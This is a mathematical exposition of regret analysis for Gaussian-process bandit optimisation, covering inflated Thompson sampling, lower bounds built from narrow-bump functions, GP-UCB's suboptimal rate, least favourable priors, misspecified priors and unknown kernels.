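The usual analysis of GP-TS fails for a fixed f, so Chowdhury and Gopalan increase the standard deviation of each draw to roughly the half-width of the confidence interval. The regret is then of order γ_T√T up to logarithms, as Iwazaki notes in *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (2026). This is the same order as for GP-UCB.

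Inflating the posterior standard deviation has a Bayesian interpretation. In *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors*, Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) raise the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 and divide the prior covariance by α. For Gaussian noise, the two changes together leave the posterior mean unchanged and divide the posterior variance by α. Multiplying the standard deviation by five is therefore equivalent to setting α = 0.04.

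Roy and colleagues bound the expected regret on a fixed f, averaging over the noise and the algorithm's draws, without a grid or a high-probability confidence interval. Their proof requires αtε_t² < 1, where ε_t is the rate at which the posterior concentrates around f, so α must shrink as the horizon grows. The resulting inflation is of the same order as Chowdhury and Gopalan's, as is the regret for Matérn kernels.

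### What the hard functions look like

Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved that the worst-case expected regret of any algorithm is at least of order

T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d))

for Matérn kernels, and at least of order √(T(log T)^(d/2)) for the squared exponential kernel. Their hard functions are needles in a haystack. Each is nearly flat except for one narrow bump of height 2ε, and the possible functions differ only in where the bump is. A calculation without constants explains the exponent:

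1. With a Matérn kernel, a bump of height ε and width w has norm of order εw^(−ν). The narrowest bump with norm B has width (ε/B)^(1/ν), which leaves room for M = (B/ε)^(d/ν) separate positions.
2. Detecting a bump of height ε at one position takes about σ²/ε² trials, so searching all positions takes about Mσ²/ε².
3. The algorithm loses about ε per round until it finds the bump. If ε is such that the search takes all T rounds, the regret is Tε, which has the exponent above.

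With ν = 5/2, d = 1, B = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the bump for a million rounds is about 0.0018 high and 0.08 wide. It has 13 possible positions, each needing 79,000 trials, and the regret is about 1,800. For 1,000 rounds, the bump is 0.03 high and has four possible positions. The hard function therefore changes with the horizon, and regret on any single function may grow more slowly than the worst-case rate.

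Draws from a GP prior almost never look like this. By a standard estimate, the prior probability that all values of f lie within ε of zero is about e^(−cM) for some constant c, with the same M as above. Since M grows like a power of T, such functions add almost nothing to BCR. A typical draw has a peak whose height and curvature do not change with T, which makes a rate of about √T possible for most functions under the prior. Iwazaki expects that analysis to give about √T for a fixed f that falls away quickly enough from its maximum, but does not expect it to improve the worst-case rate.

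The table gives the exponent of T in each setting, ignoring logarithmic factors. The third column is for GP-UCB with a larger regularisation parameter, whose derivation follows.

| Matérn kernel | GP-UCB and inflated GP-TS, order γ_T√T | GP-UCB, tuned regularisation | Lowest possible worst-case exponent | GP-UCB on most draws from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 5/2, d = 1 | 0.667 | 0.643 | 0.583 | 0.5 |
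| ν = 5/2, d = 2 | 0.786 | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.5 |
| ν = 5/2, d = 5 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A draw from a Matérn GP with smoothness ν belongs to the RKHS of any Matérn kernel with smoothness below ν − d/2, so a user could apply a worst-case theorem to GP draws by running the algorithm with one of these rougher kernels. For ν = 5/2 and d = 1, the best regret exponent obtainable this way is 0.6, slightly worse than the 0.583 of the original bound under the prior.

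*A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (Ma and Scarlett, 2026) extends the lower bound to every non-constant continuous kernel on a compact domain, showing that the worst-case expected regret is at least of order √(Tγ_T/log T). It also proves that, for every algorithm, some function of norm at most B causes regret of this order in a single run with probability at least 1/4, so the lower bound is not due only to rare runs with very large regret.

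### Why GP-UCB misses the best rate

Several algorithms match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. SupKernelUCB (Valko et al., 2013) was the first. It and its successors collect data in stages, so that the points in a stage do not depend on the noise in that stage and the narrow confidence interval for points fixed in advance applies. Lee and Javidi (2025) point out in *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* that, for Matérn kernels, algorithms that use only the smoothness of f also reach the best rate.

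GP-UCB does worse, at least in the proofs. Janz, Burt and González (2020), in *Bandit optimisation of functions in the Matérn kernel RKHS*, obtained sublinear regret for every ν > 1 by splitting the domain and fitting a separate GP to each part. Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, then showed that splitting is unnecessary. They replace the noise variance in the posterior formulas with a larger regularisation parameter ρ. Treating B and the true noise as constants, the argument runs as follows:

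- A larger ρ reduces the noise part of the interval, whose width becomes of order 1 + √(γ/ρ).
- The posterior variances at the chosen points now add up to order ργ, so the regret is of order √(Tγ) · (√ρ + √γ).
- Here γ is the maximum information gain computed with ρ, which for a Matérn kernel is about (T/ρ)^(d/(2ν+d)).
- The best choice makes ρ equal to γ. Both are then T^(d/(2ν+2d)), and the regret is of order T^((ν+2d)/(2ν+2d)).

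Wang and Zhang describe this as the best bound known for GP-UCB, and their own theorem explains why it still falls short. They define the optimism level L_t as the product of the confidence parameter and the regularisation parameter. If the confidence intervals are valid with a little room to spare, and both parameters grow at most moderately, some function in the class makes the expected regret of GP-UCB at least of order

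T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) · L_T^(ν/(2ν+d)).

The hard functions are again bumps at unknown positions. GP-UCB keeps returning to an empty position until its interval there is narrower than the height of the bump, which takes about L_T/ε² trials rather than σ²/ε². Replacing σ² with L_T in the calculation for the lower bound gives the formula. With the choice of Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu, L_T is about T^(d/(2ν+2d)) and the exponent is (ν+2d)/(2ν+2d). This matches their upper bound up to logarithms, so no better analysis of the same algorithm could improve the exponent.

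Narrower valid intervals would allow a smaller L_T. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, expected that the √γ_T in the width could be replaced by a logarithmic term. Hu and Simchi-Levi showed in November 2026 that this is impossible for general kernels. Their counterexample uses a kernel that is the sum of a linear kernel in one coordinate and a periodic kernel in another, and the objective is a straight line with slope −B in the first coordinate. The sampling rule chooses the first coordinate of each point using the noise in earlier readings, which steers the estimated slope away from its true value. With probability at least 6/11, the error at one point chosen in advance is of order B + √γ_T posterior standard deviations. It is not known whether the same can happen with a Matérn or squared exponential kernel alone, and GP-UCB might never choose points this way.

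Some papers nevertheless credit GP-UCB with the optimal rate. Roy and colleagues do so when reviewing earlier work, but the result in question is for SupKernelUCB. *On Improved Regret Bounds in Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Noise* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives the optimal rate for both GP-UCB and GP-TS from an interval of B + √(2 log(1/δ)) standard deviations. That interval is correct for points fixed in advance, but the construction of Hu and Simchi-Levi shows that an interval of this width can fail more than half of the time when points are chosen adaptively. The derivation therefore needs a further argument that the interval holds at the points GP-UCB and GP-TS choose.

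### When the average equals the worst case

Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher prove their worst-case bound by averaging. They place the bump at a position drawn uniformly from the M possibilities and show that any algorithm has high regret on average, so at least one position must cause regret at least as high as that average. A worst-case lower bound proved this way is also a lower bound on BCR under a prior designed to be difficult.

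The minimax theorem shows that this method loses nothing if the designer finds the most difficult prior. For a class of functions and a fixed horizon T,

max over priors of (lowest BCR of any algorithm) = min over algorithms of (highest expected regret on any function).

The prior that attains the left side is called least favourable. The left side cannot exceed the right, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. For the two sides to be equal, algorithms must be allowed to randomise, so that a random choice between two algorithms is itself an algorithm. The class must also be compact, and the expected regret of each algorithm must vary continuously with f. A finite class satisfies the last two conditions, as does the set of functions with RKHS norm at most B if the kernel is continuous, the domain compact and the noise normal. Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook *Bandit Algorithms* (2020)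 covers the relation between the two kinds of regret in detail.

In the earlier two-arm example with a gap of 1, the least favourable prior gives each arm an even chance of being better. The strategy that always plays arm 1 has a BCR of 10 under the lopsided prior and 500 under the even prior. The strategy that tests both arms has a BCR of 20.8 under either prior.

In Russo and Van Roy's example of linear rewards with coefficients on a sphere, rotating the problem leaves it unchanged. Any algorithm can therefore apply a random rotation before it starts, which makes its expected regret the same for every coefficient vector, so the uniform prior is least favourable. Thompson sampling needs no added rotation. Where no such symmetry exists, Russo and Van Roy suggest that a user who wants good worst-case regret should put more prior weight on the hardest functions instead of using a uniform prior.

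The theorem can also turn a bound for all priors into one for all functions. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013) reports that Russo and Van Roy's method bounds the BCR of Thompson sampling by 5√(TK log T) under any prior, for K independent or dependent arms with rewards between 0 and 1. The bound therefore holds for the least favourable prior, so in settings such as Bernoulli rewards some algorithm has worst-case regret of at most 5√(TK log T). The theorem does not identify that algorithm. Thompson sampling under one fixed prior may do much worse on some functions, because the bound for all priors lets the algorithm change with the prior.

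For GP optimisation, the least favourable prior is very different from a GP. It must spread its weight over functions that are hard to optimise within the horizon T, such as those that are nearly flat except for one narrow peak, and it changes with T.

### A prior that is wrong by a bounded factor

Now let f be random, but with a true prior that differs from the one the algorithm assumes. Let D be the largest value, over all functions, of the true density divided by the assumed density. Russo and Van Roy show that

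BCR under the true prior ≤ D · BCR under the assumed prior

for the same algorithm in both cases. The proof takes one line: the regret on each function is non-negative, and changing the prior multiplies the weight of each function by at most D.

With ten independent Gaussian arms, if the assumed standard deviation is 20% too large, the density ratio peaks at 1.2^10 ≈ 6.2, when all ten values are zero, so the BCR can be at most 6.2 times the theoretical bound. If the assumed standard deviation is too small, the true density has heavier tails than the assumed one, so the ratio has no upper limit and the bound is infinite.

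Regret can still be low when this bound is infinite. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the BCR under the true prior is at most the root mean square of the density ratio (true to assumed) times the root mean square of the regret, both computed under the assumed prior. With ten arms and an assumed standard deviation 20% too small, the first factor is only 2.6. It stays finite as long as the assumed standard deviation is more than 71% of the true one. For GP-TS, Takeno and Iwazaki's second-moment bound limits the second factor, so the BCR under the true prior is still at most of order √(Tγ_T log T).

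High-probability bounds are less sensitive to D. The same one-line argument applies to the probability that the bound fails on each function, so a joint guarantee with failure probability δ under the assumed prior has failure probability at most Dδ under the true one. A user of GP-UCB can allow for this by setting δ/D in place of δ, which adds 2 log D to the confidence parameter:

| Arms, with the standard deviation assumed 20% too large | D | Increase in the bound on BCR | Increase in the 95% bound for GP-UCB at 1,000 rounds |
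|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 6.2-fold | about 5% |
| 100 | 83 million | 83-million-fold | about 35% |

The inequality also covers a single fixed function f. If f has probability p under the assumed prior, we can take the true prior to be one that always produces f, which gives D = 1/p. The regret on a function with prior probability 1% may therefore be up to 100 times the BCR. This bound is pessimistic in at least one case. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) shows that, with two actions and two candidate models, regret under a poor prior is of order √(T/p), so the factor is 10 rather than 100.

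A wrong prior can cause large regret when D is large. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with safe arms that succeed half of the time and risky arms that may succeed three quarters of the time. The assumed prior gives each risky arm only a 1/T² chance of being that good, so the probability that Thompson sampling tries any risky arm in T rounds is of order 1/T. When a risky arm is better, Thompson sampling therefore loses 1/4 in expected reward in nearly every round. Here D is of order T², so the inequality gives no useful bound.

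Small errors in the prior can also accumulate, because Thompson sampling draws from its posterior in every round and the error can change its choice each time. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) shows that when the assumed and true priors differ by ε in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give any event, Thompson sampling can lose about εH²/2 in reward over H rounds. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 rounds, the loss is about 50.

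### Two GP priors on a continuous domain

Russo and Van Roy note in a footnote that the density ratio exists only if the assumed prior gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true prior. GP priors on a continuous domain often fail this condition. Feldman and Hájek proved in 1958 that two Gaussian distributions either assign probability zero to the same events or are concentrated on disjoint sets of functions.

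Scaling the kernel is enough to make the true and assumed priors mutually singular. Suppose the true kernel is k and the user assumes 1.44k, which makes the standard deviation 20% too large. On n points with an invertible covariance matrix, the largest ratio of the true density to the assumed density is 1.2^n whatever the correlations, and it grows without bound as the points fill the domain. In the eigenfunction expansion, the average of w_m² tends to 1 for draws with kernel k and to 1.44 for draws with kernel 1.44k, so the prior can be identified from a single complete function.

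Yet the error barely affects the algorithm. Using 1.44k gives the same posterior as keeping k, dividing the noise variance by 1.44 (understating it by about 30%), and multiplying the resulting posterior standard deviation by 1.2. The density ratio is sensitive to fine details of f that no algorithm could learn from noisy trials.

For Matérn kernels with the same ν in up to three dimensions, Zhang proved in 2004 that a density ratio between the two priors exists exactly when the prior variance divided by ℓ^(2ν) is the same for both kernels. For example, with ν = 1/2 on the unit interval, a true variance of 1 and length scale of 0.5 satisfy this condition when the user assumes a variance of 2 and length scale of 1. The density of the true prior relative to the assumed one is then at most √2 · e^(1/2) ≈ 2.3. If the true and assumed values are swapped, the ratio still exists but is unbounded.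 If only the length scale is wrong, no density ratio exists. Squared exponential kernels with different length scales never have one.

### Unknown kernels

A user who is unsure of the kernel can put a prior on it. If the assumed prior is a mixture of several GPs and the true GP has weight p in it, the density ratio is at most 1/p, even if the GPs are supported on disjoint sets of functions. With eight equally weighted length scales, the loss is at most a factor of 8, provided that the true length scale is one of them.

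Sandberg and Chehreghani (2025), in *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, analyse Thompson sampling when the objective is drawn from a mixture of Gaussian-process priors with different kernels. In every round, their HP-GP-TS algorithm draws a kernel according to its posterior probability, then draws a function from that kernel's posterior and picks its maximiser. Because the drawn kernel and the true kernel have the same distribution given the data, the algorithm uses each kernel, on average, in a fraction of rounds equal to its prior weight. The Bayesian cumulative regret is therefore of order √(Tγ̄_T log T), where γ̄_T sums each kernel's information gain over its share of the rounds. For eight equally likely Matérn kernels with ν = 5/2 and d = 1, this sum is 5.7 times the gain of a single kernel, rather than 8 times. Sandberg and Chehreghani also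 found errors in the proofs of two earlier bounds for algorithms of this type.

Unlike HP-GP-TS, PE-GP-TS does not use a prior on kernels. It discards a kernel when the sum of its prediction errors exceeds a threshold, and its regret bound holds with high probability for whichever kernel on the list is true. However, the bound contains the sum of the posterior variances at x*, which the proof does not control. The same sum was the obstacle in the single-run analysis of ordinary GP-TS. In the experiments, both PE-GP-TS and HP-GP-TS had lower regret than a comparable upper-confidence-bound method, and the regret of HP-GP-TS did not grow with the number of candidate kernels.

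Most users fit the kernel's length scale to the data as they go, which can fail badly. Wang and de Freitas (2014), in *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters*, built an objective on the unit interval with a broad bump of height 2 at 0.1 and a bump of height 4, ten times narrower, at 0.9. Expected improvement, which picks the trial with the highest expected gain over the current best, was stuck on the broad bump after 60 trials unless it hit the narrow one by luck. Early readings came from the smooth part of the function, so the fitted model became overconfident everywhere.

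Their remedy is to put an upper limit on the length scale and lower that limit whenever the algorithm evaluates five points in a row where it is already very certain of the objective's value. The regret bound holds for a fixed function f in the RKHS of the kernel with the limiting length scale. It is of order γ_T^(3/2)√T, which is worse than the bound for GP-UCB with a known kernel.

Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, address the same overconfidence by raising the likelihood to a power α, as Roy and colleagues do, but they leave the prior covariance alone. This amounts to assuming a noise variance of σ²/α. For the point a, after one reading of 1 with noise variance 0.25, taking α = 1/2 has different effects in the two schemes:

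| Posterior at a | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Roy and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Li and Luo | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Li and Luo's version also shrinks the estimate towards the prior mean. In their regret bound for expected improvement and related rules, a smaller α reduces the noise terms but not the term that comes from the norm of f, so lowering α does not always help. In a one-dimensional example with a maximum of 0.93, the run with α = 0.1 had found the peak by the tenth iteration, while the best readings with α = 0.5 and α = 1 were about 0.82. Their practical method lowers α when prediction errors are larger than the model's uncertainty implies and raises it as the predictions improve. The regret bounds cover only a fixed α, and Li and Luo list a bound for the adaptive method as an open problem.
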